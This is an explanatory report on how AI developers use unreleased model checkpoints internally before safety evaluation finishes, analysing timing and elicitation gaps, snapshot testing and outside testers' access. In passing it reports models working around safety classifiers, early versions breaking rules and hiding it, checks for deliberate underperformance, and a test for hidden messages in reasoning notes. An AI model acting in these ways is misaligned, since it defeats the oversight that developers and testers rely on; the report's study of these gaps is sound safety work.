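# Internal use of AI models before evaluation is complete: timing and elicitation gaps

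## From training run to release: checkpoints, scaffolds and tests

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often use a new model internally before they finish testing it for dangerous abilities. Their employees may then be using a later version than the one the testers examined, and may be running it with better tools and larger budgets. The timing gap is the difference in capability between the version in use and the version with available test results. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a single version does with the strongest tooling available and what it does under test conditions. The larger these gaps are, the less a company can learn from its safety tests about the model its staff are using.

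### The stages of a model's life

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The pretraining data for Claude Mythos Preview consisted of web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the model's *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.

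Post-training is everything after that first pass. The developer fine-tunes the network on smaller sets of chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding model, the tasks might be thousands of broken programs to repair. The model can keep getting more capable during this stage, and it may already be good enough for employees to want to use it.

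Throughout the training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, also snapshots. A name such as Claude Mythos Preview therefore covers a series of checkpoints that may differ in ability, and a score for "the model" means little unless readers know which checkpoint the testers ran.

In theory, the remaining steps happen in order. The company carries out its formal evaluation, meaning the tests and written judgment on which it bases its published risk assessment. Then it releases the model to the public or a restricted group, and employees start using it in their work.

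In practice, training, internal use and evaluation can overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that the company's coding team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

Anthropic's employees had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports findings from monitoring internal deployment, so employees were using the model before its evaluation was complete. The findings include rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. Models can also do practical work during prerelease testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models helped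 the company's engineers complete software migrations during this testing that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Some evaluation now takes place before employees first use a model. For GPT‑6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check on the model's behaviour that must be completed before internal use begins (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Other tests can follow after staff get access.

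Months can pass between that day and release. GPT‑4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public had it (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*). The model may also change during that time. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that internal systems can change continuously through further training, integration and redeployment. They conclude that there is probably no natural moment to report on one.

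### One coding task, several ways to run it

Suppose a company's payroll program pays some people twice whenever a month ends on a Sunday. The task is to find the fault among several hundred files of code and fix it. Hidden checks then test the fix by running the program on awkward dates.

A model by itself only produces text. If someone pastes in one file and asks for a fix, it has to write the fix without seeing the other files. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, the model can search all the files, run the program for a month that ends on a Sunday, read the error, edit the code and run it again. A more elaborate scaffold might keep notes between sessions or have a second copy of the model review the fix.

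An evaluation harness consists of the scaffold, tasks, budget and scoring used to test a model. An Anthropic engineering post draws much the same line between the infrastructure that runs tests from end to end and the "agent harness (or scaffold)" that enables a model to act as an agent. The post also separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. In the payroll case, the model may well write that it has fixed the fault, but the outcome is whether the program now pays everyone once. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tries to clear up the confusion between "harness" and "scaffold".

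An important setting is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A model with a small budget may run out while it is still reading the payroll files, whereas one with a large budget can try three repairs and test each. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that using more computation when running a model can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what one would expect from its training computation.

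Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, budgets or fine-tuning. In automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview's biological and chemical abilities, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied its failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, and in most tests let it reason at length before answering. An evaluator with the payroll task might notice that the model never runs the program, add an instruction to do so, and see the next attempt succeed with the same weights. A failure in the harness can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has yet found the conditions under which it appears.

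Refusals are another reason for a low score. If a tester asks the model to break into the payroll program rather than repair it, the version meant for the public may decline. The resulting zero reflects its refusal training and is weak evidence of its skill at breaking in. Developers therefore also make a helpful-only version, which they train to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Stix and colleagues observe that companies keep such versions from the public for security reasons but experiment with them in their own research. An employee whose tools run on a helpful-only version may therefore have access to abilities that outside customers do not.

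Refusal training changes the weights, so a helpful-only version is a separate checkpoint. Classifiers that run outside the model and block requests don't change the weights. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and Anthropic sells them as two configurations with different safeguards, so for measuring capability they are one checkpoint under two sets of conditions.

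### Two definitions of internal deployment

Writing for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively" by the organisation that develops it. By "system" they mean the weights together with things such as prompts and databases, so the definition covers part of the scaffold.

Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively". They define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks within the lab, meaning those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A model that does this work counts even if the public can also use it, because the questions about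 its autonomy and the controls on it are the same either way.

An employee who gives the payroll repair to an unreleased checkpoint is using an internally deployed system in Apollo's sense, because only the company has access to the model. The job probably does not count under the privileged-task definition, because payroll does not shape AI development. If the company then releases the model and the same employee asks it to repair the code that trains its successor, a task that does shape AI development, Apollo's definition no longer applies, even if the model keeps every permission it had inside the company. Read strictly, Apollo's definition also excludes a model such as Claude Mythos Preview once a few outside partners have access.

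Charnock and colleagues grant that exclusivity matters in its own right, because the abilities of a model nobody outside has seen may be especially hard to assess, as may the harm that could follow if someone stole it. They would call such models "unreleased models" and discuss them separately, though they add that any such model in use is very likely to be doing privileged tasks anyway. That is plausible for a frontier lab, but a focus on privileged tasks would still miss a checkpoint that staff tried only on office chores.

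Their definition is more useful for deciding what companies should disclose. The timing and elicitation gaps need a wider term because they can arise whenever people inside the developer work with a model for purposes other than testing it. Internal use means all such work, whether or not the model is public, and covers both of the employee's jobs.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let C(m, s) stand for the performance of checkpoint m in scaffold s on a fixed set of tasks, say the number of repairs it completes out of a hundred like the payroll one. "Used" is the checkpoint that employees have and "tested" the one with available results. "Internal" is the company's own tooling, taken here as the strongest scaffold available, and "harness" is the test set-up with its budget. The quantity of interest is the distance between what employees have in their hands and what the test results show:

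Total gap = C(used, internal) − C(tested, harness)

Adding and subtracting C(tested, internal), the score of the tested checkpoint in the company's own tooling, splits this into two parts:

Timing gap = C(used, internal) − C(tested, internal)

Elicitation gap = C(tested, internal) − C(tested, harness)

The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Repairs completed out of 100 (invented) | Evaluation harness | Internal scaffold |
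| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested checkpoint | 40 | 58 |
| Checkpoint in use | 46 | 70 |

The total gap is 30 repairs (70 − 40). The timing gap accounts for 12 of them (70 − 58) and the elicitation gap for the other 18 (58 − 40).

The order of the two changes affects how the total is split between the gaps, but not the total itself. If the checkpoint changes first, within the harness, the newer weights add only 6 repairs (46 − 40), and moving them into the internal scaffold adds 24 (70 − 46). The split differs because the scaffold adds only 18 repairs when used with the older checkpoint. Something like this would happen if the older checkpoint rarely ran the payroll program after editing it, so that a tool for running programs helped it little. The formulas above count the 6 extra repairs (24 − 18) as part of the timing gap, but this is only a convention.

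A better model can also gain less from a scaffold. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 beat it with a minimal, vision-only harness. The extra tools presumably made up for weaknesses that the newer model didn't have.

Published comparisons often change the model and the harness at once. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, alongside GPT‑6 Astra, and *GPT‑6 Astra* reports only their combined effect on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web. Tasks finish 1.9 times faster than with the previous model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, in the setup users had at the time. Measuring how much the model and the harness each contributed would require testing the old model in the new harness or the new model in the old one.

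Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe the same difficulty in academic papers, which often test models that are already out of date. They track three components: the age of the model, the choice of a weaker model from the same family, and missing information about settings such as tools and scaffolding. They decline to combine the three into one figure. They do multiply losses in an illustration, where nine settings that each preserve 95% of performance together preserve 63%. This assumes that the settings are independent, which they say is a simplification. Their example factor for scaffolding also comes from a comparison that changes both the model and the scaffold.

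Either gap can be zero. Employees who use a released model usually have the checkpoint that the company tested, which leaves only the elicitation gap. That gap is also zero if the testers' harness is as strong as any other at the company. The timing gap can be negative if staff stay on an early checkpoint while testers move on to a better one. It may be widest on the first day of internal use, when the latest test results may still be for the previous model.

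## When employees start using a new model

To work out how long employees used a model before its evaluation was complete, an outsider needs to know when they first had access, when formal evaluation ended and when the company released the model. Developers announce releases, but the first two dates are harder to find. Claude Mythos Preview is the only model in the table below with an exact date for the start of internal use.

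### Dates by model

The evaluation dates in the table are publication dates, so testing ended on or before them. Most come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and publishes summaries of its prerelease work. METR published its summary for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (METR, 2026) and its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (METR, 2026). The dates for GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 come from the list of updates on METR's website.

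Google was using an internal model by June 2026, though the evidence is indirect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies used them.

A dash means that the cited documents contain no date. The developer may have published one elsewhere.

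| Model | Start of internal use | Evaluation record | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex (OpenAI) | During its own training; no date in the announcement | No end date in the announcement | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | April 2026, to selected partners |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | – | METR summary, 9 June 2026 | June 2026 |
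| GPT‑5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | METR summary, 26 June 2026 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Before the system card; no exact date | METR summary, 1 September 2026 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | – | METR summary, 22 September 2026 | – |
| GPT‑6 Astra (OpenAI) | After a blocking alignment evaluation; no exact date | – | September 2026 |
| Unnamed internal model (Google) | By June 2026 | – | – |

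For the Claude 5 models and GPT‑6 Astra, the order of some events is known, but not the time between them. Anthropic was monitoring employees' use of Claude Mythos 5.1 before it finished the system card, and OpenAI completed at least one check on GPT‑6 Astra before staff began using it. Neither fact shows whether employees had the model for a week or three months before release.

Outside reviews can lag much further behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in August, and assesses the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. By then, most Anthropic employees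 had been able to use at least one newer model since late September.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. The company worried that the model might do damage when interacting with internal infrastructure. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to wide internal use. The first early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026.

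Anthropic's employees started using the model quickly. In March, the company surveyed 130 of them about how much the model had increased their output, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. Tests also showed that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones and could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of these findings, Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and offered it to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

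Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff first had access to the model. Until then, outsiders had no published assessment of a comparable Anthropic model. The most capable model in the company's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable".

In the card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, which is two years of progress compressed into one, though it was less confident of this than for any previous model.

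The 42 days are only a rough measure of the timing gap. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the card on the final snapshot, but employees had started with an earlier one. If the model improved in between, the card describes a more capable model than staff had on the first day. The gap was widest in late February, when the published results still described Claude Opus 4.6, and had closed by 7 April if employees were using the final snapshot by then. The 42 days are short compared with the six months or so that OpenAI's staff had GPT‑4 before the public did, though Anthropic's models were improving quickly in 2026.

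### GPT‑5.3‑Codex and its own training

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the company called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. Codex tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers see how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model and to find bugs in how the software presented context to the model.

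It is not always clear which weights were used for this work, because Codex is an agent that can run on different models, and OpenAI credits some of these jobs to "Codex" and others to GPT‑5.3‑Codex by name. OpenAI does say that staff used earlier versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to improve the training and support the deployment of later versions, so some of the model's internal use happened before the final checkpoint existed.

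GPT‑5.3‑Codex also helped to analyse its own trial use. During alpha testing, an early trial before release, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model completed per turn. The model came up with several simple text-matching rules to estimate, for example, how often it asked clarifying questions and how users responded. It ran these rules over all the session logs and reported its conclusion. Because the alpha data contained many counterintuitive results, a data scientist then used the model to build new data pipelines. This was surely faster than doing the analysis by hand, but a flaw in the model's analysis could distort the company's view of the model.

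GPT‑5.3‑Codex is the first model that OpenAI has classified as having High capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from end to end. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the date of the classification or of the first internal use, so readers can't tell whether employees were already using early versions when OpenAI classified the model.

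### Why developers start early

The most obvious reason to use a new model early is speed, as the GPT‑5.3‑Codex account shows. A model that can debug a training run is most useful while training is still under way. If the company waits, its researchers spend the weeks before release with a weaker assistant, and a competitor that does not wait gains ground.

Employees also find faults that prepared tests miss, because their work is varied and they notice when a model deletes the wrong file or reports success too soon. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its own safety processes only after using Claude Mythos Preview internally, and that early internal versions took some troubling actions. If outside customers had been the first to use the model for long, messy jobs, they would presumably have run into the same behaviour.

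Another use is generating training data. A strong model can write practice tasks and worked solutions, and the developer can train the next model on those that pass an automatic check. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview partly on text from other models, as the previous section noted, and Charnock and colleagues list generating training data among the privileged tasks of internal models. Neither source shows how much of this text comes from unreleased checkpoints, but developers have a clear incentive to use them because the newest model will often write the best examples.

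Some evaluations can't begin until people are using the model. Anthropic's autonomy evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which assessed the model's ability to work without supervision, included a staff survey, and the alignment assessment drew on reports from pilot use. A developer that had to finish its whole evaluation before any employee used the model couldn't collect this evidence. A small pilot group could supply the same evidence with far fewer people, although it might take longer to find rare failures.

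### How large the lead is

The best public estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones comes from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart plots public and internal Anthropic models by their score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own index on a different scale, so AECI scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

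METR's chart places each internal model on the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public model from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic withdrew its public model Fable. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

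The average lead hides large changes, because the lead jumps when staff receive a new model and drops when the company releases it. In a hypothetical example, employees get a model 8 points ahead of the public one, Anthropic releases it after 42 days, and the next internal model arrives 25 days later. The lead is 8 points for 42 days and zero for 25, so it averages about 5 points, even though employees never have a model that is 5 points ahead.

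Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, takes the current trend on METR's chart to be 29 points a year. The lead in months is then:

12 × 5 ÷ 29 ≈ 2.1

Brinton's other two figures, 4.5 and 5.4 points, come to 1.9 and 2.2 months.

The rate is much less certain. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year, and multiplying that by the other estimates converts them to points a year.

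| Growth relative to the earlier rate | AECI points a year | A 5-point lead in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the 95% interval) | 22.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the 95% interval) | 42.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 (highest of the alternative analyses) | 44.3 | 1.4 |

So the average lead was about two months, and plausibly between six weeks and three and a half months. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider, because the table treats the earlier rate as exact, which it isn't, and takes Brinton's 5 points at face value.

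The choice of models also affects the estimated rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) At 1.7, the 5-point lead equals 2.3 months. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate was only 1.4 times the earlier rate.

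Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress, could fit the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone isn't enough, but finds that a jump combined with a smaller rise in the rate fits the chart quite well. dprkay suspects that progress for much of 2026 ran at about 1.5 times the earlier pace. Most of Brinton's period falls in those months, so if dprkay is right, 2.6 months would be the better conversion.

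Brinton's estimate could be too low for several reasons. A small team may have a model for weeks before most of the company does, as the Codex team's use of early versions suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so the chart may omit stronger checkpoints. The estimate also depends on whether an analyst counts Claude Mythos Preview as public from April, when the partners got it. If so, the lead falls at that point; otherwise, it continues until a comparable model reaches everyone.

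At other times the lead was small. Two internal models on the chart, labeled Model 2 and Model 3 Early by METR, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks they are other checkpoints of the same pretrained models and converts the difference into about three weeks of progress. An employee who switched from the public version to one of these would have gained far less than the average lead.

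A lead over public models also differs somewhat from the timing gap, which compares the checkpoint in use with the checkpoint that has test results. For outsiders the two are often close, since developers tend to publish a model's results when they release it. Inside the company, testers may have had results for weeks, which would make the timing gap smaller than the lead. The lead can also continue after testing ends, for instance if a company evaluates a model thoroughly and decides not to release it. Two months is therefore a fair estimate of the timing gap for outsiders looking at Anthropic's internal models, and probably an overestimate of the gap for Anthropic itself. There is no equivalent chart for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

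### Whether the lead will grow

Faster progress widens the lead in capability even if the calendar delay stays the same. A two-month delay meant a lead of 2.5 AECI points at the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, and it means a lead of 4.8 at 29 points a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The delay before public release may also grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work that a public release requires and internal use doesn't: classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as slide design. Patel argues that a company racing to build the next model will come to see this work as a distraction. Releases may also become unpopular if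 each one threatens another group of jobs, and revenue from today's models may look small compared with the gains from reaching superintelligence first. Patel infers these predictions from incentives, and probably gives too little weight to how badly these companies need revenue to pay for computing power.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of 24 November, reports similar evidence from more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

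The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to place on a scale. Mills does give concrete examples. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also responsible for some serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. These examples don't show how much the models themselves contributed, because the results also depend on the tools, the computing budget and the people directing the work. Brinton's figures are consistent with the Axios account, because they stop in late September and the lead could have grown over the next two months.

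Slower training could also shrink internal models' lead over public releases, because internal checkpoints would improve less each month. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning for safety reasons after a series of incidents in 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work.

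Rules could have a larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days, and Brinton would restrict internal research to models the public already has. Under either of these stricter rules, the company's AI researchers could not use a model for their work before the public had it, although employees in other jobs might still get earlier access.

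Safety measures that apply only to release can lengthen the time employees have a model before the public does. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If employees can keep using a model until it meets such requirements, each week of delay adds a week to their lead. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

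## Which checkpoint is tested, and for how long

Training produces new versions of a model, called checkpoints, faster than anyone can fully test them. Automated tests are quick enough to run on many checkpoints, but trials with human participants take much longer, so a developer may run such trials only once. It then has to argue that the results still hold for the version its employees use or the one it releases. Outside testers have the same problem and less time, because they often receive an unfinished version a few days before release.

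### Testing several snapshots

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, throughout training. The snapshots it tested included several with full safety training, several helpful-only versions and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. To be cautious, Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot achieved.

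A combined record takes the highest score on each type of test across the snapshots tested. In an invented example, one snapshot passes 60% of biology tests and 40% of hacking tests, while a later one passes 50% and 55%. The combined record is 60% and 55%, though neither snapshot achieved both scores. A weak result from one version doesn't cancel out a strong result from another, and lucky runs push the combined scores up. But the record covers only the snapshots the company tested. If employees later receive a version that passes 70% of hacking tests, the record understates that version's hacking ability.

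Anthropic also compared successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks, looking for signs that the model had started to underperform on purpose. On eight tasks, an earlier snapshot did clearly better than a later one. Three of these were weapons-related, and later snapshots often refused to answer them. The helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly, so the ability was still there. Anthropic traced three more drops to tests where scores were already near the maximum and to a quirk in short contexts. It attributed the last two to harmless variation, without fully understanding them.

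Anthropic found eight drops in about 200 tasks, which is reassuring if a later snapshot's scores are used to describe an earlier one. The result is much less helpful to a developer that applies old results to a new version, because that developer needs to know about gains in ability and Anthropic was looking for losses.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. Its slower evaluations were red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities, and an uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic ran both on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It compared the snapshots' automated scores and concluded that the earlier one had "comparable risk-relevant capabilities" to the released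 model. Red-teaming and the uplift trial are the tests closest to real misuse, but applying their results to the released model depends on the automated scores.

### From a near-final checkpoint to a release

An early public example of this argument concerns o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published the same day, stated that the results applied to the full family of o1 models and that exact figures for the production model might vary slightly. It did not list the checkpoints behind each result.

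Readers soon noticed that o1 scored worse on some tests than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released in September. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz (2024) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who explained that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released model was better. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published the results under o1's name, as evidence that o1 was safe to release, without running these tests on the released version.

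On 19 December, OpenAI added a section on checkpoints to its card (OpenAI, 2024). It had tested refusals and other everyday safety behaviour on the released model, but had used a near-final checkpoint for external red-teaming and for the preparedness evaluations, its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Both versions had the same base model (the network after pretraining), but the released one included "incremental post-training improvements" in how well it followed formats and instructions. OpenAI judged that the checkpoint's results still applied to the released model.

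This explanation came two weeks after the release. By then it was out of date for many users, because OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December that the card explicitly does not cover.

OpenAI carried over fewer test results for o3‑mini, a smaller reasoning model. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI again made small post-training changes to a near-final checkpoint with the same base model. Only the red-teaming results and two tests of persuasion with human participants came from the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI ran all other tests on the final model, so it had to justify reusing results only for the tests that are slowest to repeat.

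### What the argument needs

To carry a result forward, a developer doesn't have to show that two checkpoints would get the same score. It has to show that the newer one stays below the level at which the company would need stronger safeguards. Let T be that level and let d be the most that the later changes could have added to the score. The old result is good enough if:

C(tested, s) + d < T

If the threshold is 80 and further training could add 15 points, a model that scored 70 in testing could cross it, while one that scored 20 would remain far below. The same small change in training therefore becomes harder to dismiss as models get closer to the thresholds. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out its thresholds for weapons and automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

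A developer can keep d small under four conditions, each of which can fail: the base model is the same, the training change is small and well understood, spot tests on the new version agree with the old results, and users have no new tools or larger budgets.

Keeping the same base model rules out the jump that a new pretraining run can bring, but post-training can still change the model a lot, particularly its behaviour. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview. Nearly all of them, and all the severe ones, involved versions that came before some of the most effective training changes. In rare cases an earlier version broke a rule and then tried to hide it, but Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version. The final snapshot's record of good behaviour therefore doesn't describe the February version, though its capability scores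 may do so reasonably well.

The size of a training change is also a poor guide to its effect. Better instruction following can matter a great deal for a model that has to use tools, even if it probably matters little for one that answers questions. METR, which tested o1's ability to work without supervision, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were likely spurious, including cases in which the model used its tools incorrectly. At that rate, a model that failed 60 of 100 attempts would have about 42 spurious failures. If better instruction following turned half of those into successes, the model's score would rise from 40 to 61. According to OpenAI's later section, external red-teaming, which presumably includes METR's work, was done on the checkpoint that followed instructions less well.

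Sometimes a developer relies instead on how quickly it expects a model to change. Anthropic ran one resource-intensive test of Opus 4.6 on a pre-final snapshot. The test looked for information hidden in the wording of the notes the model writes before it answers. Anthropic expected the final model to give similar results, because such hiding would emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already complete. This argument is reasonable for a behavior that develops gradually, but it wouldn't work for an ability that appears suddenly once a model becomes reliable enough to finish a long task.

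Spot tests are the most direct evidence, but they can show a difference between snapshots only if the tasks are hard enough and there are enough of them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in each of ten trials. A snapshot that was much better at hacking would get the same score, so Cybench could not distinguish the two. If two snapshots each attempt 100 tasks once and succeed about half the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

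The condition on tools and budgets can fail even when the weights don't change. GPT‑5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT‑5.5 but uses more parallel computation on each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for the standard setting as strong proxies for Pro, and reports separate tests where the company judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risks or safeguards. This is better than the practice Mowshowitz criticised in 2024, when the o1 results didn't cover o1 pro, a similar setting. But OpenAI still has to predict where the extra computation will matter before measuring its effect. The same problem arises when employees have unusual tools or budgets, and the developer would have to test their set-up too.

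### How long outside testers get

Developers give some outside groups access to a model before release, including METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most useful guide to their access is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which quotes developers' system cards and testers' reports. Chen compiled it with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries. It omits models for which nobody published how long testers had access, so the sample may not be typical.

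Most periods in the table come from the primary documents Chen quotes. The dates for GPT‑5.5 come from SecureBio's report; SecureBio is a biosecurity group that tested the model. A dash means Chen's compilation has no entry for that detail, although the developer or tester may have published it.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Version | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1‑preview, September 2024 | METR | – | 6 days |
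| GPT‑4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Most work in one week |
| o3 and o4‑mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT‑5, August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, November 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 4 November | Two weeks |
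| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | – | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | – | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January | –; no formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unnamed outside partners | Early snapshot | – |
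| GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days |
| GPT‑5.6, 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | – | – |

The sources don't all count testing periods the same way. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 and o4‑mini agree if OpenAI counted working days. Chen warns that access beginning seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of testing. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, and the rest may have gone to other tests or preparation.

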